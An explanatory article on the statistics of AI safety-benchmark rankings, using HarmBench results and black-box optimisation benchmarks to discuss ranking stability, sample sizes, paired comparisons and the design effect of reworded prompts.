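# Do safety rankings of AI models hold across test instances, and how many instances does an evaluation need?

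## What it means for a ranking to hold across instances

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model responds to requests for harmful things, such as a phishing email or directions for making a weapon. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside researchers run them to compare models from different companies. Each model gets a score, usually the percentage of requests on which it did something harmful. Sorting the scores ranks the models from safest to least safe.

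A safety test contains a limited number of requests, each in one wording, and another team covering the same harms would have written different ones. Ranking stability is the extent to which the order of the models stays the same when the requests, wordings, replies or grader change. Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms face the same difficulty and have dealt with it for more than a decade by randomising their test problems.

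### How requests become a ranking

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides a public collection of 510 harmful requests, called behaviours. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. The text-only requests include 200 that are short and self-contained, 100 that ask for copyrighted material, and 100 that supply background first. One of the requests with background gives a profile of a voter and asks for an email persuading her that a political party stuffed ballot boxes. The collection covers seven types of harm, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment.

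The team wrote the requests by hand. They gathered the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, had GPT-4 summarize them, and used the summary as a guide to what a public chatbot should not do. They then removed or altered requests that many people might make for good reasons, such as requests for encryption code, which security engineers use as well as extortionists.

One such request is an item, the basic unit of a safety evaluation. Mazeika's team built HarmBench mainly to compare attacks, which are methods of getting a model to do what it would normally refuse, but researchers can also send the items to a model unchanged. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one reply from each of six models to each of the 400 text items. A judge, which in such a test is a language model following written instructions, then labelled every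 reply harmful or not harmful. Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and it was also one of the six models tested. A model's harmful-response rate is the share of items for which its reply was labelled harmful.

Under one version of the judge's instructions, the models ranked as follows, from lowest rate to highest: MiniMax M2 (2.9%), GPT-4.1 (3.7%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (8.3%), Kimi K2.5 (8.9%), GLM-5 (11.9%) and DeepSeek V3 (17.8%). The gaps between adjacent models are very uneven. Out of 400 requests, more than twenty separate DeepSeek V3 from GLM-5, while two or three separate Sonnet from Kimi.

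A gap that small could come from almost any step in the process. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs, meaning two sampled replies to the same request, may differ. Zhang set the models' temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. That removes most of the variation but doesn't show what a user at ordinary settings would get. The judge that labels the replies can also make mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues trained a judge whose labels matched human ones in about 93% of cases on a validation set. An error rate of 7% would do little harm to a ranking if it affected all models equally, but it could easily swap two models with close scores if it affected one more than the other.

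### The same problem in optimisation

Optimisation means searching for the input at which a function takes its lowest value, such as the wing shape with the least drag. In black-box optimisation, the algorithm has no formula to work from. It proposes a point, receives the function's value there, and uses the values collected so far to choose the next point. Researchers compare algorithms by running them on well-understood test functions and counting how many points each algorithm tries before reaching a target value. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a platform that automates these comparisons. Its Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking (BBOB) suite contains 24 such functions.

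The simplest of them is the sphere, whose value at any point is the squared distance from that point to the minimum:

f(x) = ‖x − x_opt‖²

If the minimum x_opt were always at zero, an algorithm that happened to start its search there would win at once, regardless of its quality. The platform therefore moves the minimum to a random location, and each location gives a new instance of the sphere. Hansen and colleagues regard this location as irrelevant and vary it so that its influence averages out. If an algorithm beats its rivals on one instance and loses on the next, those results do not show that it is better at minimising spheres.

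The wording of a harmful request seems similarly incidental. Someone who wants a phishing email can ask for it in many ways, and a safe model should refuse every version. The levels of the two fields correspond roughly as follows.

| Black-box optimisation | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Problem class, such as functions with many local minima | Type of harm, such as cybercrime |
| Function, such as the sphere | Item, such as a request for a phishing email |
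| Transformed instance, such as the sphere with its minimum moved | Wording variant, such as a paraphrase of that request |
| One run of the algorithm | One sampled reply |

An instance, in either field, is one concrete version of a test problem. In a safety evaluation, it is one item in one wording, so 400 items in three wordings each make 1,200 instances. A wording variant belongs to a single item, while a shared template is a format or instruction that the tester applies to every item in the same way, such as a fixed introduction or a multiple-choice layout. The effects of separate rewordings can partly cancel across many items, but a template may shift results on all the items in the same direction.

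The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses different terms in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026): "test item" for item, "trial" for run and "LLM-as-a-judge" for grading by model. A shared template would fall under its "task settings". The guide mostly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing.

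### Where the comparison is loose

Moving the minimum of the sphere function doesn't change its shape, which anyone can check from the formula. A rotation preserves every distance, and with it every hill and valley of the function, but it can still affect some algorithms. Brockhoff, Tušar and colleagues (2016), in *Using Well-Understood Single-Objective Functions in Multiobjective Black-Box Optimization Test Suites*, note that a rotation generally destroys separability, the property that lets an algorithm minimise a function one variable at a time. They also warn that some instances of a function may be harder than others. Even so, the designer of the test knows exactly what the transformation changed.

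Whether a paraphrase asks for the same thing as the original is a matter of judgement, and that judgement can be wrong. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, rewrote 370 harmful requests in four ways and used a language model to check whether each new version kept the original intent. By its classification, 91.9% of the paraphrases did, as did 82.4% of the versions that posed the request as an indirect or hypothetical question. Some of the indirect versions had softened a harmful request into an abstract one, and a harmless answer to such a question is not evidence that the tested model has become safer. The same language model also graded the replies for harm, so a systematic error in how it interprets requests could affect both measurements.

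A computer can also produce as many random spheres as a researcher wants from a chosen distribution, but there is no comparable generator for the things people might ask a chatbot to do. The scores differ too. A run of an optimisation algorithm yields a count that can range from a handful to millions, whereas a reply in a safety test usually yields a yes or a no, from which a tester can learn much less about how close the two models are.

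### These items, or requests of this kind

Published scores directly support only a claim about the items in the test, such as "model A scored better than model B on these items." Given the replies and the judge's labels, that claim can be checked by comparing the scores, regardless of how the models would have done on other items. People who choose a model because it came out ahead are usually relying on a broader claim, that model A is safer than model B on requests of this kind. Nearly all such requests have never been given to either model, so the broader claim requires an inference from the tested items to the untested ones.

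*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST staff analysed results from 22 language models on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. On a test of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the questions chosen for the test may happen to suit one of the models.

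Estimating that uncertainty requires an assumption about how the test questions were chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes they were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Standard sampling theory can then separate the variation in difficulty between questions from the variation in a model's replies to the same question. Asking the same questions again reduces only the uncertainty caused by varying replies.

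HarmBench does not fit very well with the supposition that requests are drawn from a pool, because people wrote its requests for the benchmark, using a policy summary and a list of things to avoid. The most natural population is perhaps all the requests that the same people could have written by the same procedure. That is narrower than everything a malicious user might type. For example, it leaves out most requests with a plausible innocent purpose, which a malicious user could also make.

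Optimisation researchers have had the same argument about their own test functions. In *Benchmarking in Optimization*, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) hold that a problem set must represent the real-world situation of interest to support general conclusions. They also repeat a warning to be cautious about extending a result to other instances, and very cautious about extending it to other classes of problem. The safety literature supports the stronger warning. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four safety tests for agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. They found no evidence that the four rankings agreed, with agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim that a ranking holds across instances therefore needs to specify the kind of instance. A model's rank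 on a list of harmful requests may be a poor guide to its rank on a test of whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

### A ranking that flips

Rewording a test's requests can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 50 requests. Model A complies with 3 of them and model B with 4, so their harmful-response rates are 6% and 8%, and A ranks as safer. The tester then rewords all 50 requests, keeping their meaning the same. Now A complies with 6 and B still complies with 4, so the rates are 12% and 8%, and B ranks as safer.

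Each result is correct for the instances it was measured on. A tester who used only one wording would have reported that A was ahead with the original and B with the rewording. Over all 100 instances, A complied 9 times and B 8 times, which gives hardly any reason to prefer either. B's score was the same for both wordings, but it may not have fulfilled the same 4 requests each time.

A model's rank can change because of how other models react to a rewording, even when its own behaviour barely changes. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on their 370 requests, both in the original wording and in paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the third-lowest rate of harmful compliance in the original wording and the highest in the paraphrases. Converted into counts, its rates mean that it complied with about 55 requests in the original wording and 53 in the paraphrases. It fell to last place because the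 two models ranked below it improved more. DeepSeek-V3 went from about 70 requests to 51, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 56 to 49.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Researchers commonly express the agreement between two rankings as a single number, Kendall's tau. To compute it, take every pair of models and check whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Then subtract the number of pairs in opposite order from the number in the same order, and divide by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties,

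tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If one wording ranks four models A, B, C, D from safest to least safe and another ranks them B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the second ranking were B, C, D, A instead, three pairs would keep their order and three would reverse, and tau would be 0. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Between the original wording and the paraphrases, Gemini 2.5 Pro traded places with two other models, so two of the ten pairs reversed and tau is 0.6.

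Tau does not reflect how far apart the models are. In the original wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro was one request ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and about fifteen ahead of DeepSeek-V3, but the two reversals count equally. Tau also does not distinguish a swap at the top of the list, where a buyer may be choosing, from one at the bottom. One swap between neighbours lowers tau by 0.33 when there are four models but by only 0.13 when there are six, so a tau of 0.87 among six models means that exactly one pair has changed places.

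## Statistical theory: how many instances a comparison needs

Two models are more likely to switch order on a new set of requests when the gap between them is small and when their scores vary more from one set to the next. A tester can estimate that variation before running the evaluation, given rough values for a few quantities.

### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a model answers N instances, R times each. Its score on run r of instance i is the sum of three parts:

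y_ir = μ + b_i + e_ir

Here μ is the model's average over all instances of the kind in question, b_i is the amount by which instance i departs from that average, and e_ir is the luck of a single run. The mean score over the whole test is then μ, plus the mean of N values of b, plus the mean of N × R values of e. A mean of independent values has the variance of one value divided by the number of values, and the variances of independent parts add up. So

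Var(mean score) = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N × R)

where σ_b² is the variance between instances and σ_w² is the variance between runs on the same instance. The square root of the total is the standard error. A conventional 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

Adding instances reduces both parts of the variance, while adding runs reduces only the part from σ_w². If a claim is only about the instances in the test, the σ_b²/N term drops out because those instances are fixed. This is why NIST found benchmark accuracy less uncertain than generalized accuracy.

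A model in a safety test complies with request i with probability p_i. The variance of p_i across requests is σ_b², and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is σ_w². Their sum is always p(1 − p), where p is the overall harmful-response rate. With one reply per request, the standard error therefore depends only on p and the number of requests. For example, a model with a 5% rate on 400 requests has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points.

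### Many instances or many runs

The total number of runs, T = N × R, is usually fixed. The variance is then (R × σ_b² + σ_w²)/T, which grows with R, so the best choice is R = 1, with every run on a new instance. Campelo and Wanner (2020), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, credit this result to Birattari, who showed it for optimisation algorithms in 2004. Chiarandini, Paquete and colleagues, in *Experiments on Metaheuristics*, also prefer one run per instance when the total is fixed.

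An example from Miller shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Then σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6, and 600 replies give these standard errors:

| Items | Replies per item | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 30 | 6.7 |

Birattari's result assumes that a new instance costs no more than another run. That holds for a random shift of the sphere function, but a harmful request costs more because someone has to write and check it. If an item costs c times as much as a reply, the variance for a given budget is lowest with R = √(c × σ_w²/σ_b²) replies per item. With Miller's variances and items that cost 50 times as much as replies, R is ten. A tester who has already used every item in a benchmark can only add replies. In Miller's example, a second reply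 to every question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness of single replies, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. For example, suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single reply per question is then exactly as noisy as before, and averaging several replies no longer reduces the noise.

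With one run per instance, the tester also can't tell how often the model fails on a particular instance. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 400 requests. It may always comply with those 20 and always refuse the other 380, or it may have a 5% chance of complying with each request. The mean score and its standard error are the same in both cases, but a developer would repair the two models differently, and a malicious user who can repeat requests would get many more of them fulfilled by the model that fails at random. Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy*, raise the same objection for optimisation algorithms. They recommend choosing enough instances to detect a difference across the problem class and, separately, enough runs to measure the difference on each instance to a chosen accuracy.

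Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, say that the balance between repetitions and test problems depends on the research question. A study of whether a method generalises has more reason to give up repetitions for extra test problems. Whether a safety ranking would hold for other requests is also a question about generalisation.

### Counting replies as if they were instances

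If a tester collects 30 replies to each of 20 requests, using all 600 labels as the sample size understates the standard error. In Miller's example, it gives 2.0 points when the true figure is 6.7. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Campelo and Wanner treat the number of instances as the effective sample size for any claim about a problem class, and warn that counting runs instead can leave the real confidence level far below the stated one.

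The remedy is simple. The tester averages the replies to each request first, and then computes the standard error from the 20 averages.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Some requests tempt most models and others tempt hardly any. If two models answer different sets of requests, a difference in the sets adds noise to the comparison. If they answer the same ones, much of that noise cancels. The variance of the difference in mean scores, with one score per item for each model, is

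Var(A − B) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B))/N

where Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of the scores across items and Cov(A, B) measures how far the two models do well and badly on the same items. In Miller's illustration, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 have a variance of difference one third lower than unpaired scores.

In optimisation research, Chiarandini and colleagues recommend giving both algorithms the same random seed as well as the same instance, so that they share some of the random variation. This doesn't carry over easily to language models, because two models with the same seed still assign different probabilities to each word.

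Pairing requires each model's result on every item. Someone who has only two published percentages can't tell which items each model failed, and has to use the wider, unpaired interval.

### Choosing the number of instances in advance

Campelo and Takahashi object to the common habit of using as many instances as the computing budget allows. A test with enough instances will detect differences too small to matter in practice, and readers may take "significant" to mean "important". A researcher should first decide on the smallest difference that matters.

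Campelo and Wanner turn that decision into a number of instances. Their method has four inputs:

- The smallest relevant effect, d, is the mean difference between two algorithms divided by the standard deviation of that difference across instances.
- The significance level, α, is the accepted chance of reporting a difference where none exists.
- The power is the chance of detecting a difference of size d if it does exist. Its complement, the chance of missing it, is β.
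- The number of comparisons determines how much stricter each test has to be.

For one comparison, the required number is the smallest N for which

t(1 − α/2; N − 1) ≤ t(β; N − 1, d√N)

On the left is the threshold that the test statistic must pass to count as significant. On the right is the value that the statistic exceeds with the desired power when the true effect is d. Both come from t distributions with N − 1 degrees of freedom, and the one on the right is shifted by d√N. For more than about 30 instances, a simpler formula comes close:

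N ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)²/d²

At 5% significance and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 31 instances by the simple formula and 34 by the exact one.

Making several comparisons requires more instances, because each comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. Five algorithms form ten pairs. If all five are equally good and each pair has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The true figure is somewhat lower, because this calculation treats the ten comparisons as independent, but each algorithm appears in four of them. For six models, which form 15 pairs, the same calculation gives 54%.

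The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below α by testing each of K comparisons at α/K. Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It sorts the comparisons by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two algorithms were equal. It then tests the smallest p-value against α/K, the next against α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Campelo and Wanner recommend Holm's method, and comparing the algorithms only with a single reference algorithm when that answers the question. For six algorithms including the reference, this means five comparisons instead of 15.

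Campelo and Wanner tried their method on the problem of assigning jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The best available algorithm improved its schedules with six kinds of move, and nobody had established how much each contributed. They built 21 variants, each lacking one or two of the moves, and compared every variant with the full algorithm. They wanted to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations with an overall significance level of 5% and a mean power of 0.8 across the 21 comparisons. With Holm's method, this required 57 of the 200 available instances. By the exact formula, a Bonferroni correction with power of 0.8 in every comparison would have required about 65.

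Twelve of the 21 variants differed significantly from the full algorithm. The six without the Task Move did worst by far, with losses of around 50% or more. Removing any one or two of three other moves made no detectable difference. The smallest significant effect was 0.41 standard deviations, so the experiment was about as sensitive as planned.

### The numbers for a safety test

Fifty-seven instances would be a very small safety test, because the effect to be detected can be small. Suppose model A has a harmful-response rate of 5% and model B a rate of 8%. B responds harmfully 60% more often, which many buyers would care about. But the difference is tiny when measured in standard deviations, because both models refuse on most items and the few failures are scattered. If the two models fail independently of each other, d is only 0.09. For d to be 0.5, model B's rate would have to be about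 30%.

For a yes-or-no result, let u be the share of items on which only B fails and v the share on which only A fails. The variance of the difference on one item is u + v − (u − v)². If failures are independent, u is 0.076, v is 0.046, and the variance is 0.121. If instead B fails on every item that A fails on, u is 0.03, v is zero, and the variance falls to 0.029. The required number of items is (1.96 + 0.84)² times the variance, divided by the square of the gap, 0.03². With a Bonferroni correction for the 15 pairwise comparisons among six models, each test uses a significance level of 0.05/15, and 1.96 rises to 2.94.

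| Overlap of failures | Items for one comparison | Items with 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 1,055 | 1,900 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 540 | 980 |
| A's failures all among B's | 250 | 460 |

All of these figures assume one reply per item, unrelated items and a judge that makes no mistakes. Real pairs of models fall between the extremes, depending on how similar their weaknesses are. Miller expects scores to correlate positively even between unrelated models. If so, most pairs would need fewer than 1,055 items.

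Miller's own formula has the same structure, but it separates the variance between questions from the variance between replies:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between replies, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of replies per question. With ω² = 1/9 and no variation between replies, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. Collecting more replies per question lowers the smallest gap that a small test can detect. With 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and a reply variance of 1/6 for each model, going from one reply per question to ten lowers it from about 13 points to about 7.5, and unlimited replies would lower it only to 6.6.

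In Zhang's ranking on the 400 text items of HarmBench, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 were 5.9 points apart. If the measured rates were their true rates, separating the two models in a single comparison would take about 570 items with independent failures and about 125 with fully overlapping failures, so 400 may well be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 were 0.6 points apart, and separating them would take about 34,000 items with independent failures and about 1,300 with full overlap.

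A test needs fewer items to rank two models correctly than to show a significant difference between them. If the true failure rates are 5% and 8% and failures are independent, a 400-item test ranks the safer model first about 95% of the time but finds a significant difference only about 40% of the time. A ranking can therefore be informative even when the gap is not significant. For a pair like Sonnet and Kimi, however, by the same calculation, the test would give the right order about 60% of the time, the reverse order more than a third of the time, and occasionally a tie. Neighbours like these should swap order fairly often when the test is repeated with new requests.

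### When failures are rare

The sample-size formulas above rely on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few values or when nearly all of them are the same. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results from true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

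That shortfall is an average over all possible rates, and it can be much larger for rates near zero, which are common in safety tests. If a model complies with 1% of requests, a test of 100 requests will show no failures 37% of the time. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time. With one to three failures in 100, the interval's lower end falls below zero.

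A better upper bound is the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce no failures. A model with failure rate p has no failures on N independent items with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/N. With no failures in 300 items, the bound is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without a failure. Two models that both score 0 out of 300 therefore tie for first place, even though one might fail a hundred times as often as the other.

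For tests with some failures, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which kept close to their stated coverage in small samples. The Bayesian method starts with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, then updates it with the observed counts. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval is also safe to use, but it is wider than necessary.

When two models rarely fail, a difference of a few failures can be due to chance. Suppose A fails on none of 300 items and B fails on five. If the models were equally safe, each failure would be as likely to come from A as from B, and the chance that all five come from the same model is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6%. B would need six failures to bring that chance below 5%. A tester who has to choose a model anyway may prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability that one model is safer than the other.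 With uniform priors, and with the two models' results treated as independent, 0 failures against 3 in 300 items gives a probability of about 94% that the model with none is safer. That is good enough for choosing between two otherwise equal models, but with only three failures the result depends partly on the prior.

### Several wordings of the same request

Testers can enlarge a test cheaply by rewording the requests they already have. Wording variants of one request are not independent, however. A model that refuses to write a phishing email in one wording will probably refuse in the next. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two wordings of the same request, and let m be the number of wordings per request. Survey statisticians, who meet the same problem when they interview several people in one household, divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ:

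effective number of prompts = (requests × m)/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the two-level variance formula again, with requests in the place of instances and wordings in the place of runs. Take 40 requests and a correlation of 0.6:

| Wordings per request | Prompts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 |
| 5 | 200 | 59 |
| 10 | 400 | 63 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 67 |

Testing a model on 40 requests, each worded ten ways, gives about as much information about its average failure rate as testing it on 63 unrelated prompts. Most of the gain over 40 prompts comes from the first few rewordings. Finding no failures is therefore weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it would be with 400 unrelated prompts. The upper bound on the rate is nearly 5%, rather than about 0.7%.

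The value of 0.6 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. For comparison, Miller reports standard errors for MGSM, a test that puts the same 250 maths questions in ten languages. Accounting for the grouping of translations made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. At that value, the 400 prompts would be worth about 114 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

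Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against recorded model results. One check used GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its school maths problems. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 variants and measured how much a model's score varied from draw to draw. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every variant came from a different problem, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten problems. Intervals that ignored the grouping did not widen, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

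The correlation between variants was about 0.74, for which the design effect predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large. On problems not used to estimate the correlation, Qiu measured one 3.5 times as large. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of patterns. The draws from 100 patterns used up a large part of the supply, so they resembled one another more than the formula allows. A version that accounts for the limited supply predicted a ratio of 3.49, and the measured ratio was 3.52.

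Grouping does not always have such a large effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the correlation between tasks from the same repository was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu also found that the results of ten earlier systems predicted the increase from grouping for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Safety testers could likewise estimate ρ from models they have already tested. When a new model produces no failures, this is the only way to estimate ρ, because the model's own results contain no variation.

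A test with only a handful of requests, each in many wordings, has too few requests to estimate well how much results vary from one request to another. The usual correction, the clustered standard error, depends on that estimate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals with this correction were still too narrow in small samples, while intervals from a Bayesian model of the grouped data had the right coverage.

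In a comparison of two models, the relevant ρ is the correlation of the difference in their scores across wordings of the same request. If both models tend to fail on the same requests, that shared variation cancels, and ρ may be lower for the difference than for either model's own score. It can also be high, for instance if only one model tends to fail on requests about forged documents, however they are worded. More wordings of those requests would then add little information, and only new requests would show how much the weakness matters overall.

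## Controlled experiments with randomised optimisation problems

The sample-size formulas require an estimate of how much results vary between instances. Optimisation researchers can measure this variation directly by generating hundreds of instances of one problem and running the same algorithms on all of them.

### How BBOB makes an instance

Each BBOB function starts as a raw function, usually the simplest of its family, such as the sphere with its minimum at zero. The user picks an instance number, and the software turns the number into pseudo-random settings, so everyone who asks for instance 3 of the five-dimensional sphere gets the same problem. It then transforms the raw function, in steps that Brockhoff and colleagues describe:

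1. It shifts the minimum to a random point x_opt, which for most functions lies between −4 and 4 in every coordinate.
2. For many functions, it rotates the space with a random rotation matrix R.
3. It adds a random constant f_opt to every function value. Half the time this constant is between −100 and 100, and it never goes beyond ±1,000.

Leaving out some distortions that make the simpler functions less regular, the result is

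f(x) = f_raw(R(x − x_opt)) + f_opt

On the two-dimensional sphere with x_opt at (3, −2) and f_opt at 57.30, an algorithm that tries the point (0, 0) receives the value 9 + 4 + 57.30 = 70.30. Rotation makes no difference here, because a sphere looks the same from every direction. The algorithm isn't given f_opt, but the researchers know it and score the algorithm by how far its best value lies above it. That difference is 13 so far. Subtracting f_opt makes scores from different instances comparable.

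The shift removes the advantage of starting at zero, and the rotation removes the advantage of adjusting one variable at a time. The offset reveals which algorithms depend on the size of the function values rather than on which of two points is better.

Testing on several instances also allows a fair comparison between randomised and deterministic algorithms. A deterministic algorithm gives the same result on every run of the same instance, so only new instances can show how much its results vary. Brockhoff and colleagues say the usual advice is to use 10 to 15 instances. The default set may change from year to year so that developers don't tune their algorithms to it. For their own two-objective test problems, Brockhoff and colleagues suggest 9 to 19 instances, enough for usable statistics but too few to make tiny differences significant.

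The method assumes that instances of the same function differ less in difficulty than different functions do. Brockhoff and colleagues say this does not always hold for functions with many local minima and fails altogether for most combinatorial problems. On their two-objective problems, one instance sometimes took a hundred times as many evaluations as another instance of the same problem.

### A shifted sphere in a box

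The BBOB functions are defined over the whole space, and the range from −5 to 5 in each coordinate is only the region of interest. Many researchers nevertheless treat this range as a hard limit on the search, and the position of the minimum then matters.

Suppose an algorithm starts at a random point in the box. On a d-dimensional sphere, its starting value exceeds the minimum by an average of

d × 25/3 + ‖x_opt‖²

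In five dimensions this is about 42 if the minimum is at the centre, and about 122 if it is at (4, 4, 4, 4, 4). In the second case the minimum is also one unit from five of the box's walls, so an algorithm that samples evenly around its best point so far will often propose points outside the box, which it has to discard or move back in. Without the box, the two spheres would have the same shape.

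Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022), in *BBOB Instance Analysis*, examined how much instances of the same function differ. They generated 500 instances of each of the 24 BBOB functions, in 5 and in 20 dimensions. They drew 100 samples of 1,000 points from each instance and computed 65 numerical features from every sample, such as measures of how the function values are distributed. In five dimensions, many features differed significantly between instances, even for the sphere function. Part of this variation is an artefact, because one of the features that varied most changes whenever the function values are rescaled. The differences were smaller in 20 dimensions.

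A common shortcut is to use only instances 1 to 5 and repeat the runs on those. Long and colleagues found no sign that these five were less representative than any other five. They judged this by landscape features rather than algorithm performance, so an algorithm's average over the first five may not match its average over all 500.

### Eight algorithms on 500 instances

For the performance test, Long and colleagues ran eight algorithms 50 times on each of the 500 five-dimensional instances of all 24 functions, which makes 4.8 million runs. The algorithms came from Nevergrad, an open-source library, and kept their default settings:

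- Random search tries points at random.
- Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of points towards the best ones found so far.
- Differential evolution makes new points by adding the difference between two old ones to a third.
- DiagonalCMA samples from a cloud of points and adapts the cloud's size and shape. It is a variant of the widely used CMA-ES.
- EMNA repeatedly fits a normal distribution to its best points.
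- RCobyla works with linear approximations of the function and restarts at random.
- SPSA estimates the slope of the function from random steps.
- NGOpt14 selects among other algorithms.

The researchers recorded the best value that each run had reached after 1,000 and after 10,000 evaluations. For each algorithm and function, they compared the 50 results on one instance with the 50 on another, using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the results in one group tend to be lower than those in the other. They also compared each instance's results with the pooled results from the other 499. They set the significance level at 1% and applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

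Only random search came close to performing the same on every instance. This is to be expected, because a random point is about equally likely to fall near the minimum wherever the minimum is, unless the minimum is close to the edge of the search space. All the algorithms except SPSA were stable on the linear slope, composite Griewank-Rosenbrock, Schwefel, Katsuura and Lunacek bi-Rastrigin functions. SPSA's performance varied even on the sphere function. Earlier work had found that SPSA favours some parts of the search space whatever the function.

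Long and colleagues had expected the transformations not to affect DiagonalCMA and differential evolution, but the algorithms' performance varied on some functions, including the bent cigar, which has a long, narrow valley. The researchers suspect the bounds of the search space are responsible, because a shift changes how good the starting points are and these algorithms enforce the bounds. Rotation is another likely cause for DiagonalCMA. The algorithm can stretch its cloud of points only along the coordinate axes, so it handles a valley that runs along an axis better than one that runs diagonally.

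These tests compare each algorithm with itself across instances, so they don't directly test whether the ranking changes. All eight algorithms may perform significantly worse on a harder instance while their order stays the same. The ranking can also change without any significant difference, because a small shift is enough to swap two algorithms with nearly equal results. With 50 runs on each of two instances, a test at the 1% level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations, and the correction for multiple tests makes it less sensitive. Rankings could therefore change between instances even on the five stable functions.

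### Whether researchers can ignore the instance

Hansen and colleagues, who designed the platform, regard some variation between instances as intended. In a passage that Long and colleagues quote, they argue that a new instance is equivalent to a new starting point for an algorithm that treats all locations alike and ignores the boundaries. Such an algorithm takes the same steps from x_0 on a sphere function with its minimum at x_opt as it would from x_0 − x_opt on a sphere function with its minimum at zero. Its results on 15 instances then vary as they would over 15 starting points, and averaging handles both kinds of variation.

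Long and colleagues accept this for unconstrained problems but not for problems with box constraints. The disagreement matters for rankings. Any algorithm can get an unlucky starting point on any instance, which adds noise but favours no algorithm in the long run. A minimum near a boundary favours algorithms that handle boundaries well every time they run on that instance. More runs on the same instance would only make that advantage look more certain.

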